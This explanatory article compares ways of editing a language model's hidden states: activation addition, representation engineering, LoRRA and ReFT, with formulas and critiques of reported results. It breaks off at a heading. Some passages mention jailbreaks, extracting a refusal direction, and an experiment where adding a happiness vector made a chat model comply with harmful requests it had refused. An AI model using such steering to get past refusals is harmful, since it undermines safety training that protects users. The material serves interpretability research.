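# Representation engineering, ReFT, fine-tuning and feature steering: how ways of editing a language model's hidden states compare

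## What is a hidden state, and what does it mean to edit one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers who want to change a model's behavior usually reword its instructions or train it further. While the model processes a text, it holds long lists of numbers called hidden states. A programmer with access to them can also change the model's behavior by editing them during the computation, without altering the trained model itself. Researchers have pursued this idea seriously since about 2023, mostly under the name of steering.

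Several families of methods edit hidden states. Activation addition adds one fixed vector to them, usually the difference between the states that contrasting prompts produce. Representation engineering (RepE) is a research programme for locating concepts such as honesty in the hidden states and using the results to control the model. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function to edit the hidden states. Feature steering raises or lowers the strength of one direction from a large dictionary, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder has extracted beforehand. These methods differ a good deal in the resources they need and in what they can do.

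### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. For example, a model might receive the prompt "The bar closes at", shortened from an example in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here we assume each word is one token. The model then looks up a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer updates these vectors, and the vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state.

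A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it takes something from the state at one token and adds it to the state at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a non-linear function and multiplying by another matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, write the two steps for layer $\ell$ as

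$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling between the steps. Both parts only ever add. The state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have contributed so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and they point out that whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer actively removes it. That is convenient for anyone who wants to interfere. A vector that a researcher adds enters the same sum as the layers' own contributions, and every later layer takes it as input.

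Information flows only forward along the text. The state at "bar" can draw on "The" but not on "closes", so at that position the model has no way to settle whether the bar serves drinks or is a piece of metal. The state at "at" can draw on all four tokens, and the model predicts the next token from it. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_y$. The model takes the dot product of $u_y$ with the last state $h_L$ as a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

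$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\exp(h_L \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h_L \cdot u_{y'})}.$$

The system picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

Under this formula, adding a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the last state changes the score of every token $y$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot u_y$. The log-odds of "midnight" against "noon" therefore shift by $\alpha\, v \cdot (u_{\text{midnight}} - u_{\text{noon}})$, whatever the prompt. An edit at an earlier layer has no such simple formula, because the added vector passes through the attention and MLPs of all the remaining layers, which respond to it non-linearly. Researchers have to run the model and measure the effect.

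### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a hidden state can change something as coherent as a model's honesty or its choice of topic. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of hidden states, that the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a state $h$, and that adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept.

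The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers found that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, subtracting "queen" from "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". This pattern turned out to be less consistent than it first seemed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors gave the right answer to 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

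The strong version of the hypothesis claims that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version claims that some are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version. Several models arrange the days of the week and the months on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit additions lie on a spiral. Researchers also found linear structure for relations that co-occur often in the training data, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. These findings don't refute the weak version, but almost nothing could, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept isn't one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, concept and dataset whenever they claim linearity.

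One example is a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained to predict from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The hidden states represented the stones by whose turn it was, not by color as the researchers had first assumed.

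A classifier that can read a concept off a hidden state shows that the information is there, but not that later layers use it. Testing that requires changing the state and watching the output. Steering experiments do this, so they test the hypothesis as well as apply it. The mathematical arguments for linearity concern the last layer, but Lee and colleagues find that steering tends to work best in the middle of the network, for instance at layer 15 of 28 in one broad comparison. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

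### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can write about almost anything presumably needs to represent more than $d$ concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons pass information through it.

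The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model stores concepts along directions that are nearly, rather than exactly, perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have an enormous number of such directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. These small overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

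Suppose a model has $m$ features, of which any given text activates at most $k$. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that, for a fixed margin of error, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store all the features and read each one back with a single dot product. For a given $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows almost as fast as the square of $k$, whereas with a non-linear method of reading it would grow only in proportion to $k$.

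That theorem is about what $d$ numbers can hold, so it doesn't establish whether trained language models use the space this way. The usual evidence that they do is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that this can happen even when the features do not outnumber the neurons.

If models do rely on superposition, editing them has side effects. Say the directions for dogs and cats are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1. Adding 8 units of the dog direction then also raises the hidden state's component along the cat direction by 0.8. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) expect such spillover to reduce a model's abilities and coherence, and warn that several edits at once may amplify or cancel one another. The direction itself may also be impure, because a direction computed from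 a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up whatever else varied along with the concept in those examples (*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, 2026).

Garg and colleagues point out that the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one along which the model stores it. In their example, the vector that stores "cat" overlaps with the vector that stores "happy". Taking the dot product with a third vector, perpendicular to the "happy" vector, still recovers "cat" perfectly. A good detector may therefore be a poor vector to add to a hidden state.

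### The prompt, the hidden states and the weights

People can intervene in three places to change what a model does. The easiest is the prompt, which they can change without access to the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen wanted a model to bring up baseball, so they put an instruction to do so before the request. Attention carries information from the instruction's tokens into the hidden states of the tokens that follow.

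Editing hidden states directly requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send text to a company's model and receive text back can't do it. A change to the hidden states is called an intervention. It lasts only while the code that makes it is running, and it doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves through further training. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. A single weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the common way to economise. It freezes $W$ and replaces it in the computation by

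$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts $B$ and $A$ alone. With $r = 8$ that makes $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix.

This saving limits the changes that training can make. $A$ reduces any input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ uses those numbers to combine its $r$ columns, so the added output is always a combination of those columns. The number of independent directions available to a change is called its rank, which here is at most $r$. After training, a developer can compute $BA$ once and add it to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. A steering vector for one layer of a model this size has 4,096 numbers, and many such vectors require no training.

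### The four choices in every intervention

Whatever its name, a method that edits hidden states replaces the state $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ by a new one:

$$h_{\ell,t} \;\leftarrow\; f_\theta(h_{\ell,t}) \quad \text{for every position } t \text{ in a chosen set } P.$$

Editing a hidden state requires choosing the layer $\ell$ (or several layers), the token positions $P$, the function $f$ that makes the edit, and how to obtain its parameters $\theta$.

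The choice of layer matters because an edit affects only the computation after it, and because a direction that works at one layer may not work at another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that directions can drift from layer to layer. Researchers often choose the layer by trial or habit. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, because they expected steering to work reasonably well in the second half of the network. They then tested whether the method carried over to layer 17, which they picked arbitrarily.

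Information flows from earlier positions to later ones, so an edit at "bar" can influence what the model computes at "closes" and "at", but not at "The". Some methods edit a few positions in the prompt, while Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, including the marker that opens the sequence.

The function can be as plain as $f(h) = h + \alpha v$, which shifts every state by the same amount whatever it contained before. It can also depend on the state. To remove a concept with direction $v$, one can subtract exactly as much of $v$ as the state contains:

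$$f(h) = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

More elaborate functions move the state along a curved surface, for concepts that do not lie on a line.

The parameters can come from averaging, training or a ready-made dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe an edit that targeted a model's refusal of requests. The researchers averaged the hidden states over prompts that the model refused, did the same for prompts that it answered, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this for different layers and different positions after the end of the instruction, and kept the vector that steered refusal best. The steering strength $\alpha$ is also a parameter and needs a separate search. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature.

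### Two meanings of "representation engineering"

The field's terminology is inconsistent, and the term "representation engineering" (RepE) causes confusion. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) coined it in *Representation Engineering* for a particular research programme. The programme starts from whole patterns of hidden states rather than single neurons, and covers both reading concepts and controlling them. They distinguished it from "activation engineering", which adds vectors to a frozen model, because they also wanted to learn from reading experiments and introduced methods that tune representations.

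Later writers used the term "representation engineering" more broadly. Bartoszcze and colleagues and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) both survey it as an entire discipline. Barez and colleagues use it for altering hidden states directly instead of modifying weights, which also describes activation addition. From here on, "RepE" means the 2023 programme of Zou and colleagues, and "steering" means the general practice.

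## How do activation addition and representation engineering find a direction and use it?

Activation addition and RepE both begin by comparing a model's hidden states on contrasting texts. RepE also uses the comparison to measure how strongly a concept is present, tests that measurement, and offers several ways of acting on it, one of which trains the model's weights.

### Activation addition: two prompts and a subtraction

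Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start from a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each and record the hidden states that enter a chosen layer $\ell$. They subtract one record from the other, multiply the result by a strength $c$ and add it to the hidden states of the user's prompt at the same layer:

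$$v_\ell = h_\ell(\text{Love}) - h_\ell(\text{Hate}), \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,v_\ell.$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. A prompt of several tokens yields one difference vector per position. The researchers add these vectors to the first positions of the user's prompt, and attention carries their effect to later tokens. They tried this on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model whose hidden states have 1,600 dimensions. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the model steered with the Love-minus-Hate vector continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

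Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a vector is just a roundabout way of putting a word such as "love" into the prompt. They used an Anger-minus-Calm vector, which they normally took from layer 20 and added at layer 20. When they instead subtracted the two words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, and added that difference at layer 20, the model's text became barely any angrier. So most of the vector's effect comes from the processing in the first twenty layers.

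Another experiment compared adding a "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related documents and by only 0.6% on other sentences. The extra word lowered it by 11% on the wedding sentences but raised it by 13% on the others.

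At the best layer, the same wedding vector also raised the share of completions containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90%. Sentiment was harder to steer. The researchers gave Meta's LLaMA-3-8B the openings of negative film reviews and counted how often it continued them positively. Steering raised the share from 41.7% to 66.9%, but it also more than doubled the disfluency score, from 6.1 to 15.2, and made the continuations less relevant to the openings. Turner and colleagues say that activation addition preserves a model's general knowledge, but they tested this with the wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, not with the sentiment vector.

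The method is also sensitive to the choice of prompts and strength. "Love" minus a blank space had no effect on the hateful prompt, although "Love" minus "Hate" worked. A wedding vector at strength 100 produced garbled text, and a vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a scream produced gibberish. Turner and colleagues searched for the layer and strength by trial and error, tried various prompt pairs, and printed the most compelling of the first three completions for each demonstration. They disclose these choices, which mean that the printed examples show the method at its best.

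### Averaging over many pairs

With a single pair of prompts, incidental differences such as the spelling of "Love" and "Hate" also go into the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite this work as "Rimsky et al.", after the first author's other surname.)

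Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. One copy of the prompt ends in the letter for "yes" and the other in the letter for "no". The researchers record the hidden state at that letter and average the differences over a dataset $D$ of questions $p$, with $c^+$ as the answer that shows the behavior and $c^-$ as its opposite:

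$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[h_\ell(p,c^+) - h_\ell(p,c^-)\big].$$

The method is called difference-in-means because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The two copies differ by a single token, so the effect of the question's wording cancels. The model also represents "A" and "B" differently whatever they stand for. This difference remains within each pair but cancels over the dataset if each letter marks the behavior equally often.

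The formula requires only two groups of texts, which don't have to be matched pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases without matched opposites, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset from the average over the examples that show the behavior.

Panickssery and colleagues steer the model by adding the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviors on the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models. One was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Steering also added to the effect of instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigible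 behavior raised the probability to 0.79 on its own and to 0.93 with the vector added.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, did not follow the pattern. It fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when the researchers added the vector, and from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted it.

Steering caused a small but not always negligible loss of general ability. On two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the unsteered model gave the right answer a probability of 0.63. Most vectors changed this by a few hundredths. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would want to, lowered it to 0.57. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost almost half its margin over chance.

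Averaging gives a less noisy vector, but the edit still adds the same amount to every state. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation because the same edit strength can produce different levels of refusal, depending on whether the model was already about to refuse the request.

### Linear artificial tomography

RepE begins with reading. Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. It has three steps.

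Representation engineering first wraps each text, or stimulus, in a template that directs the model to the concept. For truthfulness, the template contains an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer and ends mid-sentence with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". In a test on utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it, removing the template from the scenarios greatly reduced accuracy.

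Second, they record the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would fill in the blank. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats the difference-in-means procedure on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It also uses the last token, because that token's state can draw on the whole text. For behaviors such as lying, which Zou and colleagues call functions, they instead tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and record the state at every token of its response.

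Third, they group the states into pairs, subtract one member of each pair from the other and scale the differences to a common length. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector $v$. The score of a new text with hidden state $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are usually enough.

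PCA can find a direction without labels showing which text in a pair contains more of the concept. When texts are paired at random, sometimes the first is more truthful and sometimes the second, so the average difference between their hidden states is close to zero and useless as a direction. PCA can still find the line along which the differences spread, but not which end of it means "truthful", so Zou and colleagues use a few labelled examples to fix the sign and to choose the layer. They call the procedure unsupervised, which is true of finding the direction but not of these two choices.

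### When the two directions agree

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, the first for honesty and the second for formality. Four pairs, each an honest text minus a dishonest one, give the differences

$$(4,1),\quad (4,1),\quad (4,-1),\quad (4,-1).$$

Their mean is $(4,0)$, which points purely along honesty.

Standard PCA begins by subtracting the mean. That leaves $(0,1), (0,1), (0,-1), (0,-1)$, which vary only in formality, so the first principal component is $(0,1)$. PCA has discarded the honesty shift because every pair shared it. Zou and colleagues avoid this when they study functions by flipping the sign of every second difference:

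$$(4,1),\quad (-4,-1),\quad (4,-1),\quad (-4,1).$$

The mean is now zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The average squared value is 16 along honesty and 1 along formality, so the first principal component is $(1,0)$, which matches the difference-in-means direction.

Now suppose the texts in each pair differ more in formality, so that the original differences are $(4,6), (4,6), (4,-6), (4,-6)$. The mean is still $(4,0)$, but after the flips the average square is 16 along honesty and 36 along formality, so PCA returns formality. In this simple setting, PCA finds honesty only if the squared honesty shift is larger than the variance of the formality differences.

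The difference-in-means fails in another way, because large distractions must balance out for it to work. If the fourth pair also came out as $(4,6)$, the mean would be $(4,3)$, about 37 degrees away from the honesty direction. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) notes a corresponding risk, that individual pairs can respond strongly to a direction even though their responses cancel in the mean.

Zou and colleagues report that the PCA problem occurred in a small fraction of their runs, which scored well below average because the first component had picked up some superficial feature of the sampled texts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes a related criticism using an idealized case in which every positive state equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so the first component is undefined, while the difference-in-means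 recovers the vector exactly. This criticism applies to PCA on differences that all point the same way, which RepE avoids by alternating their signs.

Software packages compute the direction differently, and users may not notice. *EasySteer* (2025) offers PCA on the plain differences, as well as a version that first subtracts each pair's midpoint from both states. That leaves half the difference and its negative, which has the same effect as balanced signs. *Dialz* (2025) uses PCA unless the user asks for the mean difference. The mean difference has become the usual choice among researchers, and *Who Moved My Z Boson?* describes it as a strong baseline and the most common way to build a steering vector.

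### Three ways to change the state

Zou and colleagues use three operations to change the hidden state $h$ with a vector $v$. The table shows each operation applied to two states, with $v = (1,0)$ and strength $\alpha = 2$.

| Operation | Formula | $(3,2)$ becomes | $(-1,2)$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $h + \alpha v$ | $(5,2)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| Sign-dependent addition | $h + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h\cdot v)\,v$ | $(5,2)$ | $(-3,2)$ |
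| Projection | $h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0,2)$ |

Unlike plain addition, sign-dependent addition pushes each state further to the side it is already on. Projection removes the concept. ReFT trains its edits and can learn addition and projection as special cases.

Sign-dependent addition suits a concept such as harmfulness, because adding a "harmful" vector to every request may make the model refuse everything. Zou and colleagues compared it with plain addition on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. They combined the requests with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that get a model to ignore its safety training. When the jailbreak was a nonsensical string of characters, the unedited model refused 16% of the harmful requests. Plain addition raised this to 81% and sign-dependent addition to 83%, a difference of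 about five requests. Without any jailbreak, sign-dependent addition reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 94% to 88%, so Zou and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they say that the model kept its efficacy on benign requests.

### A fresh vector for every input

A reading vector is fixed once the scan is finished. Zou and colleagues suspected that pushing every input in the same direction limits control, so they also tried contrast vectors. For each input, they run the model once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, then take the difference between the hidden states. Activation addition uses the same kind of subtraction, but does it once and reuses the result for every input.

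The edit covers several layers, and a change to the states at an early layer alters the states at all later ones. The method therefore edits the earliest layer first, recomputes the contrast for the next layer, and repeats this for each later layer it edits. This takes more than three times the computation of an ordinary run.

Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into training. It attaches LoRA matrices to some of the model's weights and trains them to produce the edited hidden states unaided. For a training text $x$, let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be the same text with the truthful and the untruthful instruction. At each target layer the original, frozen model supplies the target

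$$h^{\text{target}}_\ell = h_\ell(x) + \alpha\,\big[h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)\big] + \beta\, v_\ell,$$

where $v_\ell$ is an optional reading vector. Training reduces the distance between this target and the state that the adapted model computes from $x$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h^{\text{LoRRA}}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{target}}_\ell \big\rVert_2,$$

counting only the token positions in the response. An ordinary fine-tuning loss rewards the model for producing particular words. This one specifies what the hidden states should look like on the way and leaves the words to follow.

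LoRRA is therefore a form of fine-tuning. It uses gradients to change weights, and the developer can merge the result into the model like any other LoRA update. RepE thus includes weight changes as well as direct edits to hidden states, although hidden states still define LoRRA's training target. In the honesty experiments, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, so the reading vector played no part in that target. In effect, they trained the adapters to reproduce an exaggerated version of what the truthful instruction does to the hidden states. The adapters had rank 8 and trained for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

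### Reading and control on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. In its MC1 format, the model picks the one correct answer from several. The standard method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Zou and colleagues ran two experiments on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-Chat models, one on reading and one on control.

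The reading experiment does not change the model's computation. The researchers computed a LAT score from the hidden state for each candidate answer and used the scores to select an answer. They tried three sources for the direction separately: 50 questions from a science test, five examples written by a model, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. For comparison, they also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-point scale.

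| Accuracy in % | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | LAT, range over the three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.8 to 60.7 |

The rating column is a fairer baseline than the 32.3% figure, which makes the rise to about 60% look dramatic. LAT's advantage over the rating baseline depends on model size. It leads by more than 20 points on the smallest model and by 7 to 11 on the largest, but on the 13B model it ranges from slightly worse to four points better.

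Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have an internal concept of truth and often answer against it, which they call dishonesty. Their results don't fully support this conclusion, because low accuracy can also come from the standard scoring method. That method adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so every extra token lowers the score and a long true answer can score lower than a short false one.

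The readings are also less stable than one would expect from "a consistent internal concept." When the researchers added a remark in which the user guesses at random how truthful the answer is, LAT's accuracy on the 7B model fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a larger relative drop than the rating method's. When they read the state at a token inside the word "truthfulness" instead of at the last token, accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%.

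In the control experiment, the researchers edit the model's hidden states or weights and then apply standard scoring.

| Accuracy in % | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The 18.1-point improvement that Zou and colleagues highlight at the start of their paper comes from the last row, for the 13B model. The fixed vectors gained between 3 and 7 points. The methods that gained more either computed a new contrast for every input or trained weights on such contrasts. Zou and colleagues report that direct instructions to be truthful did not help.

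These results and the models tested date from 2023, so they don't establish how current systems would score. Researchers have since been less enthusiastic about treating truth as a single direction. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted their sycophancy vector, TruthfulQA scores rose only slightly. In a 2025 review of the field, Bartoszcze and colleagues accept that simple linear methods can find and manipulate a truth direction but conclude that such results don't generalize reliably to all cases.

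### Four tests of a direction

Turner and colleagues judged a vector by what the model wrote after they added it. Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment. *Correlation* tests whether the direction predicts the concept in new texts. *Manipulation* tests whether pushing along the direction changes the model's behavior. *Termination* removes the direction and checks whether performance drops, which would show that the direction is necessary. *Recovery* removes the concept completely, puts the direction back and checks whether performance returns, which would show that the direction is sufficient. They mostly carried out the first two in their paper.

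The study of utility in RepE's founding paper shows why one test is not enough. It extracted directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in five ways and ran three of the four tests, leaving out recovery. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the direction that predicted utility best, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's text little or not at all. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model evidently didn't need it. PCA did well on all three tests, but the best results came from the simpler method that most researchers now use, which takes the difference between the means of high-utility and low-utility texts.

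A direction that does well on these tests can still respond to the wrong thing. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from their honesty vector, but it also responded when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying. Their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent.

### Top-down or bottom-up?

Zou and colleagues present RepE as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithms from its parts. Researchers in that field look for circuits, small groups of connected components that together perform a task. RepE starts from whole patterns of hidden states and does not address how neurons produce them.

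The argument for this top-down view draws on other sciences. Biologists do not explain behavior atom by atom, and complex systems have properties that none of their parts has alone. Zou and colleagues add that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work, and that some networks keep functioning after researchers remove entire layers, which would be odd if everything a network does depended on specific connections. They accept that the two approaches overlap and that both are worth pursuing. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further, claiming that years of mechanistic work have failed to provide insight into AI behavior because the field rests on a flawed assumption.

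Defenders of circuit research reply that this description is outdated because the field no longer focuses on single neurons. Circuit researchers now mostly study features, which are themselves directions in the hidden states, and trace how one feature influences another. Steering also draws on circuit research, since Turner and colleagues explain their method using the residual stream, a concept from an early paper on transformer circuits.

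Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal, mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. A steering vector meets only part of that standard. Steering experiments can show that moving a hidden state in some direction changes the output, but not which computations produce that direction or are affected by it.

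In one RepE experiment, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B complied with none of a set of harmful requests, but it complied with all of them after Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness. They compare this to people, who are more compliant in a good mood. The analogy may be useful, but it doesn't identify what in the network links happiness to refusal, which a developer would need to know to repair that link.

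## What does ReFT learn that a fixed steering vector cannot do?

Researchers who use activation addition compute a vector from contrasting texts, pick a strength by trial and error, and then see what the model writes. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead starts from the outputs a developer wants and uses gradients to search for an edit that produces them. The edit can also depend on the hidden state it changes. RepE's contrast vectors also vary with the input, but they need extra runs of the model every time, whereas ReFT uses a small trained matrix to adapt its edit in a single run.

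### From swapping states to training an edit

*ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) bases the form of its edit on the interchange intervention, a method for testing what hidden states encode. A researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. For example, the researcher might copy a state from the run on "Rome is a city in" into the run on "Paris is a city in". If the model then completes the Paris sentence with "Italy", the copied state carried information about the country.

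Copying a whole state transfers everything in it. A distributed interchange intervention swaps only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. Let $h$ be the state to edit, $s$ the source state from the other run, and $R$ a matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors. The edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + R^\top(Rs - Rh).$$

$Rh$ and $Rs$ are the coordinates of the two states within the subspace, $r$ numbers each. The bracket is the difference between them, and $R^\top$ turns it back into a vector of $d$ numbers. After the edit, the state has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and is unchanged outside it. Researchers train $R$ so that the swap produces the output their hypothesis predicts, here "Italy", a procedure called distributed alignment search.

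LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) dispenses with the second input. It still needs new coordinates for the subspace, but it computes them from the current state with a trained linear function, replacing $Rs$ by $Wh + b$:

$$\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

$W$ has the same shape as $R$, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, one edit has $2 \times 8 \times 4096 + 8 = 65{,}544$ trainable numbers.

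Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and the requirement that the rows be perpendicular unit vectors:

$$\Phi_{\text{DiReFT}}(h) = h + W_2^\top(W_1 h + b).$$

DiReFT looks like LoRA, with $W_2^\top$ and $W_1$ in the roles of $B$ and $A$, but it applies directly to the residual stream, which has no weight matrices for LoRA to modify.

At equal rank, the two ReFT formulas can express the same edits. Subtracting $Rh$ in LoReFT amounts to using $W - R$ in place of $W$. In the other direction, one can always factor $W_2^\top$ into a matrix $R^\top$ with perpendicular unit columns and a small square matrix, then absorb the square matrix into $W_1$ and $b$. So when one version outperforms the other, the difference must come from training.

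### The same edit on two states

Suppose the hidden state has three dimensions and the edit has rank one, with $R = (1,0,0)$, $W = (0, 0.5, 0)$ and $b = 1$. The formula replaces the first coordinate with one plus half the second, and leaves the other two unchanged.

| State before | After LoReFT | After adding $(1,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,4,5)$ | $(3,4,5)$ | $(3,4,5)$ |
| $(6,0,5)$ | $(1,0,5)$ | $(7,0,5)$ |

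On the state $(2,4,5)$, both edits raise the first coordinate by 1. On $(6,0,5)$, the fixed vector again raises it by 1, but LoReFT lowers it by 5. If the first coordinate stood for the formality of the reply and the second for the formality of the request, LoReFT would match the reply's formality to the request's, while the vector would make every reply somewhat more formal.

No other vector would help, because adding a vector moves all states by the same amount and leaves the difference between these two at $(4,-4,0)$. LoReFT changes the difference to $(-2,-4,0)$.

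This is a statement about the edited layer only. The later layers are non-linear, so a fixed vector can still affect the final output differently from one prompt to the next. And LoReFT's own flexibility has limits. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) = (I - R^\top R + R^\top W)\,h + R^\top b,$$

a linear function plus a constant. A single edit of this kind can scale its push up or down with the state, but it can't switch on only when a coordinate passes some threshold.

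### Training, and which tokens to edit

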